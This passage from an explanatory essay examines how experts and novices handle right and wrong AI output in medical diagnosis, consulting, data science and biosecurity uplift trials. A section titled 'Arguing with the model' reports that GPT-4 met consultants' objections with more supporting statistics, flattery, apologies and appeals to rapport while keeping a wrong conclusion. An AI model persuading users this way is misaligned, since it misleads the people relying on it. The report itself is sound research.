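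Medical AI may already be in this range for some tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI starts with little information, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and then commits to a diagnosis.

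According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system was right in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the physicians were generalists. Each worked alone, whereas in a hospital they could consult a specialist.

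Microsoft compared the system with physicians but did not test physicians working with it. Its planned study at a Boston hospital will also compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. We can therefore only estimate what would happen if a physician had the final say. This estimate assumes that the physician's errors are unrelated to the system's. Of every 100 difficult cases, the system would get 17 wrong, and the physician could correct at most six of those. The system would get the other 83 right, but the physician alone would miss 53 of them. If the physician overruled the system in six of those 53 cases, the new errors would cancel out the benefit of correcting six of the system's.

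If the physician responded to disagreement as people did in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the pair would be right about 53% of the time. That would be much better than the physician alone, but 30 percentage points worse than the system alone.

### When does caution still pay?

These sums treat every mistake as equally bad. If accepting an AI error could kill a patient and a needless override only leads to an extra scan, an expert can reasonably reject many right answers to catch one wrong one. The invented expert working with a 99% accurate AI corrects five errors but replaces 89 right answers with wrong ones, so the caution is worthwhile only if each corrected error matters at least about 18 times as much as each introduced error. With a 95% accurate AI, the ratio is only about 3.5.

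The risk of overruling an AI also depends on what it reported. Overruling a negative result for an embolism usually means more tests or treatment, while overruling an alarm could leave a dangerous blockage untreated. The radiologists in the hospital study agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its alarms, so they were more sceptical where a mistaken override could be deadly. They may have been right to doubt the alarms more, since alarms for a rare condition are often false.

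Caution about AI answers helped most teams in another type of quiz tournament round, which penalized errors. An AI could answer without consulting its human teammates, and a wrong answer barred the whole team from that question and could lose it points. The AI systems were wrong in 29.4% of these attempts, compared with 20.0% for the human players. Teams could silence an AI for the rest of the game, and eight of the nine earned more points by doing so than they would have by leaving their AIs active. The exception was a strong team that silenced them too readily.

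Experts are also more justified in overriding the AI when they have information it lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists became more accurate when they saw patients' clinical histories, which the AI had not used. But the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment so poorly that the researchers estimated it would be best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction.

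Instead of leaving the expert to accept or overrule the AI, Berger and colleagues propose asking a second person, who isn't told what the AI said, to settle disagreements. In their simulations, this raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over ordinary AI advice, though it needed a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice directly. An expert who resists AI advice may therefore be the better safeguard where the AI's errors are rare but very harmful.

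## What happened when consultants used AI on tasks beyond its ability?

In a 2023 trial, management consultants with access to GPT-4 were less likely than those without it to solve a business case that researchers had designed to mislead the model. The trial is the best-known evidence that professionals overrely on chatbots in their own field, but it included no novices. In later studies, people working outside their field didn't always accept what AI produced. In one of them, outsiders did worse partly because they cut good material from the AI's drafts.

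### The Boston Consulting Group trial

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which accepts only about 1% of applicants. The results first came out as a working paper in September 2023. There was almost no rigorous field evidence at the time on how generative AI affected professional work, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

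The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. AI may help people with one task and make them worse at another that looks equally hard. Language models of the time, for example, were good at generating ideas but had trouble with basic maths.

Every consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. About half of the consultants (385) did up to 18 tasks that GPT-4 handled well, all about developing and launching a new shoe. The other 373 worked on the case that it got wrong.

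| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business case: right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Business case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Business case: coherence of the answer, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The researchers adapted the business case from the kind BCG uses in job interviews. Consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the notes changed the answer, though the spreadsheet alone seemed to be enough. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the notes, and the researchers had revised the case several times to make sure it would.

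The share of right answers was 19 percentage points lower with AI, averaged over the two groups that had it. (The article's abstract says that these consultants were "19% less likely" to be right, but relative to the 84.5% without AI the fall is about 23%.)

If GPT-4 gave every consultant the wrong answer, its accuracy *p* on this case was zero. By the formula from the first section, assisted accuracy is then the share of consultants who would have been right alone, multiplied by the share of them who did not follow the AI. By this calculation, about 16% of consultants who would have been right alone gave up the right answer when they had GPT-4, and about 29% did when they also had the training. The dermatology physicians in an earlier section gave up right answers 35% of the time. The consultants' true rates could be higher, because some of them may have prompted GPT-4 into giving the right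 answer.

The training seems to have made people defer more to GPT-4. It slightly improved their work on the shoe tasks, where GPT-4's output was good, but on the business case trained people spent less time and were right less often. The 10.6-point difference in right answers between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The BCG experiment is better evidence on whether a short course protects people from wrong output than the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, which had no untrained group, and its results show no sign of such protection. But the BCG materials taught people how to use the tool effectively, while the physicians' course also covered how to evaluate its output.

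GPT-4 also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Wrong recommendations by consultants with AI scored about 7 out of 10, after adjustment for other differences, while right recommendations by consultants without AI averaged about 6. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would often have preferred the wrong one.

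### Arguing with the model

Some consultants did question GPT-4's analysis. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh), an MIT Sloan article about a 2025 working paper, describes 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's advice on which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants. The same number had access to GPT-4 for the 2023 business case, so the study apparently draws on the same conversations. If so, about 30% of these consultants challenged the model.

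When consultants questioned GPT-4's conclusion or objected to it, its first response added statistics and other information to support that conclusion, so they did not get an independent check. If they pressed further, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be transparent, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more objections, its replies combined appeals to its credibility, its reasoning and its rapport with the user.

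This could be worse for novices. A consultant who can work out the answer from the interview notes can spot a mistake without the model's help, but someone without that skill may only be able to check by asking the model again. The study doesn't test this, since everyone in it was a professional consultant. Walsh also doesn't report how many consultants gave up a right answer because of the model's replies. Newer models may respond to objections differently, but the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat doesn't depend on how GPT-4 behaved.

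### Did the AI harm weaker consultants more?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the consultants who had AI for the shoe tasks in half by their scores on the first task, done without AI. Both halves improved with AI, and the lower-scoring half improved more.

Weaker consultants could have gained more without deferring to GPT-4 more, because when two people accept the same output, the one whose own work is worse gains more from it. The comparison also has the statistical problem that Yu and colleagues identified among radiologists, in which people with one unlucky score later seem to improve. Across all participants, scoring a point higher on the first task predicted a score only about 0.17 points higher on the second, so some of the narrowing would probably have happened anyway.

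The article gives no such breakdown for the business case, the one that matters for overreliance. Consultants who had solved the first case were 11 percentage points more likely to solve the second, and those with a year or less at the firm were 12 points less likely. But these figures average over people with and without AI, so they don't show whether GPT-4 misled weaker and newer consultants more often. Even a breakdown by skill would be tricky to interpret, because more of the stronger consultants would have solved the case without AI, which leaves more of them for AI to mislead.

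Skill within BCG also differs from expertise in consulting. The participants were early in their careers, but they were working in their field, and the researchers note that even the lower-skilled ones would seem extremely skilled in most other settings. So the trial shows that professionals with some training can overrely on AI even when their performance could affect their bonuses. It can't show whether novices would have overrelied more.

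Research on who gains from AI at work has also produced conflicting results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of law exams in which the weakest students gained enormously from AI and the strongest did worse with it. They also cite a study of small-business owners in Kenya in which strong performers benefited from AI advice, while weak performers tended to do worse when they followed it.

### Consultants doing data scientists' work

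In a spring 2024 follow-up, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data science tasks, which were outside their field. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics, so most were novices at these tasks. The researchers gave half of them ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and briefly trained them to use it for technical problems. The other half learned to use Google and programming Q&A sites such as Stack Overflow. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

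Each consultant attempted two of three tasks and had 90 minutes for each. One was to write Python code to clean and analyse data. Another tested statistical understanding, including the ability to check an AI's recommendations. The third was to build a model that predicted football results. The researchers designed all three so that ChatGPT was a useful guide but would give a wrong answer if a participant left the whole task to it.

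The table shows how many percentage points the consultants' average scores fell below the data scientists' benchmark. The prediction task had no single right answer, so the score measures how close a consultant's predictions were to the most similar set from a data scientist.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | With AI and prior coding experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
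| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

On the coding task, the average score of consultants with AI was statistically indistinguishable from the data scientists'. But the score gave credit for each correct step. Only five people with AI, out of 167 who submitted any work, got the whole task right, and nobody without AI did. The data scientists worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with AI matches an expert with AI.

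AI raised consultants' scores on the coding task and lowered them on the business case, although it couldn't solve either kind of task alone. Most consultants could solve the business case themselves, but few could do much of the coding task. Their coding scores therefore had little room to fall, and ChatGPT's partly correct work earned them points. They may have accepted many of its mistakes, but this floor effect would hide that, as it could have for the physicians who had to name skin diseases.

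Consultants with the least coding experience gained most from AI on the coding and statistics tasks. On the prediction task, however, those comfortable with coding gained 27 points, compared with about 17 for consultants overall. This may be because the task required people to decide which kind of model to use and how far to trust it, and ChatGPT could not reliably make those decisions for them.

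BCG's own research institute, the BCG Henderson Institute, noted that employees who use AI for unfamiliar work may not know enough to recognise when it is wrong.

### Outsiders who edited out good material

A novice can also fail by rejecting good output. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI could help people do the work of another occupation. The experiment took place at IG, a British financial technology company whose web analysts regularly write articles for its website. It compared these analysts with marketing specialists, who do related work, and with data scientists and software developers, who do not. Everyone outlined an article and then wrote it, some with the company's AI tools and some without.

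*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that, without AI, the web analysts wrote better outlines than either of the other groups. With AI, the differences between the groups' outlines were no longer statistically significant. For the finished articles, marketing specialists with AI matched the web analysts, but the technology specialists did not. The website AI Productivity gives average scores with AI of 3.96 out of 5 for the web analysts, 3.92 for the marketing specialists and 3.42 for the technology specialists.

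Interviews suggested that the technology specialists fell behind because they edited the AI's drafts to be short and direct, like the technical documents they were used to writing. They cut promotional language and lines that invite readers to act, and made articles too short to rank well in search engines. One data scientist, who admitted that he didn't fully understand the AI's suggestions, said that he "added random stuff" to make the article more like marketing.

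Here the novices relied too little on AI, though novices are usually described as accepting too much of its output. The technology specialists had firm opinions about good writing that they had learned in a different field. They couldn't tell which parts of the draft were good, so they cut some of the good parts. The marketing specialists didn't write such articles either, but they knew what the articles were for and could judge the drafts.

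The evidence for this account is limited. Candelon and Bojinov give no score for the AI's unedited drafts, so we can't tell how much the edits lowered the drafts' quality, or whether the technology specialists should have left them alone. The experiment was also small, with 78 employees, including 12 web analysts and 26 marketing specialists, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, an article from Harvard Business School. Because there were so few web analysts, and only some of them used AI, the lack of a significant difference between their outlines and the outsiders' is weak evidence that the outlines were equally good.

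### How experts and novices work with an agent

The studies so far mostly compare finished work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company as they worked, and asked them to think aloud while using an AI agent, a system that can carry out many steps of a task by itself. The agent was GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on participants' ratings of their own experience and skill in data science.

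Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Their dataset did not record who had left, as they were told in the instructions, so they had to construct a stand-in for leaving. By default, the agent did this in a way that made the results meaningless. For example, it might label people who work long hours as likely leavers and then use working hours to "predict" who leaves. This error, which data scientists call label leakage, would make the model seem more than 90% accurate when it was only recovering the agent's own rule.

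The researchers classified how each person planned, built and reviewed the work. The counts below leave out a few approaches, such as asking the agent questions.

| What participants did | Experts (of 8) | Novices (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Explored the data and broke the task into parts | 4 | 1 |
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 3 | 6 |
| Steered the method themselves | 5 | 1 |
| Left the building to the agent | 3 | 10 |
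| Reviewed the output critically | 4 | 0 |
| Skimmed the output | 3 | 6 |

Novices were only slightly more likely than experts to paste in the instructions and skim the results. The groups differed more in how many people took charge of the work. Four experts broke the task down, steered the agent and reviewed its output critically, while no novice did all three. Three other experts worked like typical novices. They pasted in the instructions, let the agent do the building and skimmed the results.

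Novices also misjudged how involved they would be. Before the session, participants said how much control they usually keep when working with an agent. Seven of the twelve novices then kept less control than they had said, and none kept more. Among the experts, three kept less and five kept more. Some participants said the task was unlike their usual work, which may explain part of the gap.

The experts understood their own work better than the novices did, scoring 51% on average on questions such as what data their model used, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the three had given the job to several agents and ran out of time to review the result. The experts' work was also slightly more valid (59% against 50%), but that is a small difference for a group of this size.

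The seven people who understood their work best completed less of the task, averaging 30% of what it required, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could score. Two novice designers handed in complete work but could answer none of the questions about it. One expert data scientist could answer all the questions about their own work but had completed only an eighth of the task.

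The time limit probably worsened this trade-off. The company had previously used the task to assess job applicants, who had several days to do it without AI. With more time, careful workers might have finished, and hasty ones might have checked their work.

Experts did only slightly better than novices on the error itself. Among participants who got as far as building a model, seven of nine novices (78%) and four of six experts (67%) had label leakage in their models and didn't notice. With so few people, that difference means little. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the problem were both expert data scientists. Catching this kind of error may therefore require expertise, but most experts who built a model still missed it.

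A further exercise without AI suggests that the type of error matters. Participants looked for flaws in an analysis that the researchers had prepared. More than half spotted most of the flaws visible in its text, such as a decision to leave out people who had not adopted the software under study. Almost nobody spotted flaws that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it.

### Can users tell when a task is beyond the model?

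In a data science experiment, Wiles and colleagues showed consultants a set of problems before and after the tasks and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. Afterwards, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse at predicting this than those who had not, and they were more overconfident about what it could do. Wiles and colleagues had expected them to learn from experience which tasks AI can't do. The consultants may have seen ChatGPT help them with work they could never have done alone, without being able to see where it had gone wrong.

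Knowing the field doesn't reliably show people which tasks are beyond the AI's ability either. The consultants in the 2023 trial were familiar with the kind of case that GPT-4 got wrong, and many still followed its answer. Professionals can sometimes recognise a failure from the output itself. For example, a data scientist should be suspicious of a model that predicts departures with 90% accuracy from data that never recorded any, while a designer may only be impressed by the accuracy.

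Dell'Acqua and colleagues used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and they note that a new model may bring any given task within AI's ability. They did not rerun their business case on a later model, but today's best models would very probably solve it, since it mainly requires combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. The 19-point fall is therefore a poor guide to how much harm current AI would do on the same case.

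The data science task from October 2026 still drew wrong output from a much newer model, though not from the strongest one then available. The error was also harder to find than GPT-4's in 2023, which a consultant could have caught by reading the interview notes carefully. To catch the newer error, a user had to trace how the agent had built its proxy for leaving, and most of the experts who built a model did not do that in the half hour they had.

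## How did novices handle wrong output in misuse trials?

Uplift trials show signs of both underreliance and overreliance. Novices often scored below the AI models they were using, which suggests that they rejected good output or never obtained it. They also gave many wrong answers with complete confidence. But the researchers were measuring how much AI helps, so they counted successes rather than how often each participant followed right or wrong output. Unlike several of the medical experiments, the trials had no planted errors. The evidence on reliance therefore comes from comparisons of scores and from participants' notes and behaviour.

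### Novices, experts and models on the same tests

The broadest trial is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long coding task each, with or without AI. Participants with AI could consult several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

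After adjustment, novices with AI were accurate just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% without it, so they were right about three and a half times as often but still wrong more than four times in five. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in accuracy.

The table compares assisted novices with experts who had no AI and with models working alone. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

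| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests. The experts also had no AI, so the comparison can't show whether they would have handled the same output better.

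Models alone often outscored the novices who used them. The gap was 24 percentage points on the molecular biology test and 18 on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions. On the human pathogen test, the two scored about the same.

The one clear exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects, where assisted novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that going back and forth with a model improves results on less structured problems, but the evidence is thin. The test had only 18 questions, and a score of 27.8% means five right answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 53%. Some of the questions and answers were also online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early after a few participants found the questions. The novices also had up to four hours per question,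 several models and the web, whereas each model alone got a single prompt.

### How much good output did novices lose?

The formula for assisted accuracy assumes that people who follow right output always answer correctly, so assisted accuracy is at least the AI's accuracy multiplied by the share of right output that people follow. If the output novices received was as accurate as the models were on their own, novices followed at most 51% of the right output on the molecular biology test (25.3 / 49.2) and at most 70% on LAB-Bench (42.2 / 60.5). That would be a lot of underreliance for people who could seldom answer such questions alone.

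But novices may have received worse output than this. The scores on these two tests appear to be the best model's, while participants used many models. Only a third of their messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular. Some participants may also have asked incomplete questions, as the lay people with medical scenarios did. The shortfall therefore includes failures to get good output as well as failures to use it.

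The scoring is a further complication because, on several of the tests, a participant had to pick exactly the right set of statements from a list of four to ten. A novice who accepted a model's correct judgment on nine statements and overruled it on the tenth would get no credit for the question. Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and novices with AI needed fewer than those without it throughout.

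The floor effect makes overreliance even harder to see in these scores, because novices seldom had a right answer of their own to give up for the AI's wrong one.

Novices had more accuracy to lose on one task, a long exercise in virology design. The researchers gave every participant the main research paper behind the exercise. Novices without AI scored 58.2%, and those with AI scored 53.4%. The difference could easily be chance, since only about 15 people did the task, but this was the only one of the eight task sets on which AI access didn't raise the average score. The assisted group's scores also fell slightly as they worked. Some of them may have replaced correct readings of the paper with wrong AI output, but this can't be determined from the scores alone.

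### Did novices check what the models told them?

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify its output, and that 51.9% expressed uncertainty about which model's answer to trust. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question and did outside research to settle it. Another, who felt stuck when trying to understand a question more deeply, responded "by either relying on the model or just moving on".

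The 83.1% is a generous measure of checking. An AI system read participants' notes and recorded whether they mentioned verifying output at least once, so a person who checked one fact in several hours of work would count. It is also unclear whether the percentage is a share of people. The paper says its percentages are based on 57 participants, but no whole number out of 57 gives 83.1%, whereas 64 out of 77 does. The researchers probably counted each person once for every set of tasks they worked on.

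Trying to verify a wrong answer also doesn't always reveal the error. By the same method, only 16.9% of novices with AI mentioned correcting a major error, and some of those errors may have been their own. Many probably checked one model against another, which doesn't catch a mistake that both make. One participant wrote that they didn't feel particularly stuck because the models generally gave similar answers. Agreement also made people follow the advice more in the used-car experiment.

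Requests for direct answers were about as common as checking. The notes of 80.5% of novices with AI mentioned asking a model outright for an answer, for example by pasting in the question. Zhang and colleagues also observe that more deference went with better scores, though they give no statistic. We would expect this if the models were right far more often than the novices, even if the most deferential novices were no better at spotting errors. It could also arise without deference helping anyone, if people deferred more on the tasks that models did best.

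The researchers conclude that underreliance may partly explain why novices did worse than the models. That seems right, but participants' confidence suggests that overreliance was common too. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Most of them couldn't have reached these answers alone, so many of the confident errors probably came from the models.

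Novices without AI were right even less often when fully confident, about 35% of the time. AI access made full confidence a somewhat better sign of a right answer, but it also made high confidence much more common. If 40% of assisted answers and 10% of unassisted ones came with full confidence, there would be 22 confident errors per 100 assisted answers and six or seven per 100 unassisted ones. Some confident errors are due to strict scoring, which could count a nearly perfect answer as wrong.

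The researchers couldn't measure reliance item by item, because they didn't record novices' answers before the novices saw any AI output. They asked for a best guess every 30 minutes, and by the first one most novices with AI access had presumably used it. They logged nearly all the conversations, so someone could compare the models' replies with the answer key. But a novice who consulted three models might have seen two wrong answers and a right one, and choosing any of them would have meant following some AI output and rejecting some.

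Participants' motives may also have affected how carefully they checked. Most who answered written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. In the film-question experiments, paying people for accuracy made them slightly more cautious about wrong AI answers. Someone with a strong reason to succeed might therefore check more than the trial participants did.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

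Another limitation of written tests is that nothing happens to a participant who accepts a wrong answer. In a laboratory, a wrong instruction may ruin an experiment, and the failure may be obvious even to someone who couldn't have spotted the error beforehand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks, which used safe materials and together stood in for the work of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

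Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). It was reasonable to expect a large gain from AI because, by early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

This null result is partly another floor effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Success was so rare in both groups that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

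After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest gain is more likely than not, but the data are also compatible with a loss of about a quarter or a much larger gain. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

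The most direct evidence on wrong output comes from a task in which participants had to work out which materials they needed and request them from a long list that included irrelevant items. The models often gave wrong answers on this task. Participants with AI submitted their first request sooner than those without it, but they were no quicker to submit a correct one, apparently because they spent the time they had saved on mistakes.

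This looks like overreliance, since a novice who recognised the errors would have held back the request. But the internet group made wrong requests too, and the trial's results don't show how many of the AI group's mistakes came directly from a model. Successful completion of this task was also the only one of the 22 steps that a smaller share of the AI group reached than of the internet group.

Results were better for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (*P* = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The success rate without AI was high enough that wrong output could have lowered it noticeably, but it did not. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for this task. Participants could also try again as often as they liked, so a bad instruction may have ruined an attempt without preventing them from eventually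 succeeding.

Experience seems to have made participants more sceptical of the models. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think that it helped them less, while the internet group, which had no AI, became more convinced that it would have helped. The consultants who used ChatGPT for data science became more overconfident about what it could do. One likely reason for the difference is that people can see when a laboratory experiment fails, but a flawed analysis can look sound. The rise in the internet group's expectations suggests that people can easily overrate an AI they haven't been able to test.

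How much people used the models did not predict their success at growing cells. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded a picture, though pictures could have helped a model judge how an experiment was going. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Choosing a video over a chatbot isn't necessarily underreliance, because a video can show movements and visual signs that text conveys badly.

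Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, or to ask the right follow-up questions. This would fit the requests for materials, but the trial had no expert group for comparison. They also suggest that participants weren't skilled enough at prompting, even though everyone had four hours of training in using language models, including how to handle invented answers.

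The researchers tested whether prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on growing cells and found no sign that it did, but the estimate was imprecise. For each standard deviation of extra experience, the benefit of AI, measured as an odds ratio, could have been anywhere from about two-thirds smaller to a third larger. Experience also varied little among participants. The average score was about 5 on a 30-point scale, and the entry rules excluded anyone with real practice. The test compared complete beginners with people who had taken a class or two, so it can't show how a trained biologist would have done.

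Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the effect of AI didn't depend on their scores either.

These results may also understate what novices can do with AI now. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in the kind of analysis that the mid-2025 models often got wrong. But according to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the trial setting.

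### Errors that novices can see

A much smaller laboratory study shows what can happen when a novice notices that something is wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. All ten had internet access, and five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

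On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished all three days. Within two attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A final chemical test confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without it had made the intended product. A difference of one person is almost no evidence of the size of the uplift.

While designing the study, the researchers had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none, which caused a lot of confusion.

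The novices didn't need training in biology to see that the machine had no red button, so they could tell that the instruction was wrong, but they couldn't work out from that how to use the machine. A trained technician would probably have ignored the instruction and carried on. Expertise can therefore protect people from wrong output both by helping them notice it and by helping them know what to do instead.

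The o1 model seemed to fix the problem, but its answers were often so long and detailed that they slowed people down. A novice may have to read the whole answer, where an expert can skip to the useful part.

The study can't show how often wrong output left people stuck, because an expert helped participants who didn't know how to go on, sometimes with writing a better prompt. Someone working alone wouldn't have this help, and Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made the task easier.

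### A false answer that most experts would have believed

Other errors give no visible sign. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested how well people could predict the effects of releasing a hypothetical organism. He had just co-written a long report on its dangers and ran the test before the report came out, so neither the participants nor the models could have read the answer. The 12 participants all had graduate training in biology but didn't know about the danger. Ten used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 with web search for an hour, and two used web search alone.

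People with AI scored 28.5 out of 100 on average, and the two without it scored 43.5. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. An old magazine article on a related idea scored 36 under the same marking scheme.

The model's false claim about the organism made it seem less dangerous than it was. Participants appeared to largely accept the claim, which led them to overlook several important factors. Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to give away anything that would earn marks. The summary it wrote for him after 15 minutes scored 80.

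The model could therefore produce much better output than the participants got from it. Esvelt says he asked for examples and told the model to reconsider its claims whether or not they were right, while the participants mostly accepted its first claims. Challenging a model doesn't always work so well. GPT-4 defended its wrong conclusion when consultants objected to it, and a smaller Claude model scored 5 because it repeated the same false claim about the organism even when Esvelt questioned it.

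Esvelt also knew the answer, which must have helped him decide what to pursue and when to stop. He accepts that his prompts may have contained hints. The scores compare a summary written by the model with answers written by people, and a language model assigned them.

The participants had far more training than the novices in the other trials, but it didn't protect them. Better-informed biologists might have done no better. The report and a related article had 43 authors between them, all of whom at first doubted that the organism could be dangerous, and many changed their minds only after a long investigation. Experts have little reason to question a wrong answer that matches what most of them already believe, so the test is a poor guide to how specialists handle ordinary errors in their own field.

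### Writing a plan and revising one

Novices seem to gain more from AI on written work than in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory tasks as mixed, and suggests that the size of any benefit may depend on what users already know.

The UK's AI Security Institute has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology experiment. The institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models are now up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

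A ratio like this doesn't show how novices dealt with wrong output. If 4% of people wrote a feasible plan without AI, almost five times as many would be just under 20%, and just over 80% of people with AI would still have written an unworkable one. If 16% wrote a feasible plan without AI, nearly 80% would with it, and only just over 20% would fail. In either case, some of the unworkable plans would probably contain AI errors that the writer had missed.

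The largest trial suggests that the effect of AI also depends on whether people already have a plan of their own. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The 527 non-experts generally had to have taken at least one college-level course in a related subject without completing a degree in it, although the nuclear part did not require a course. They wrote plans for fictional scenarios, and nobody carried any of them out. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

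One group wrote plans with an unreleased Amazon model from the start. A second wrote them with only a search engine. A third also began without the model, then used it on another day to revise their plans. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model clearly improved the plans both when people wrote them and when they revised them. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model and added safeguards, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

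In at least one of the four areas, the model improved either writing or revising and worsened the other, and both effects were statistically significant. Either pattern could involve overreliance. If revising with the model made plans worse, people may have replaced sound parts of their own work with poorer output, as the radiography students gave up right answers. If starting with the model made plans worse, they may have built on a bad first draft because they had nothing of their own to compare it with.

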